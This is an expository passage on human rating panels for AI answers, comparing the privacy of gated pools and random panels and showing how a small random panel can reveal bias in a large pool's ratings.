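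Neither kind of panel is more private than a gated pool by default, because the operator usually knows who the members are. A separate company can keep the names and give the developer only codes, but the members must then trust that company. Members can at least know in advance which questions they will see, and those who rate assigned prompts reveal less than arena visitors who type their own.

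A developer can also use a small random panel to check a large gated pool. If both groups rate the same 200 pairs of answers, and the pool prefers firm recommendations 60 per cent of the time but the panel 45 per cent, the pool's ratings are a poor guide on that point, however carefully the developer has verified the accounts.
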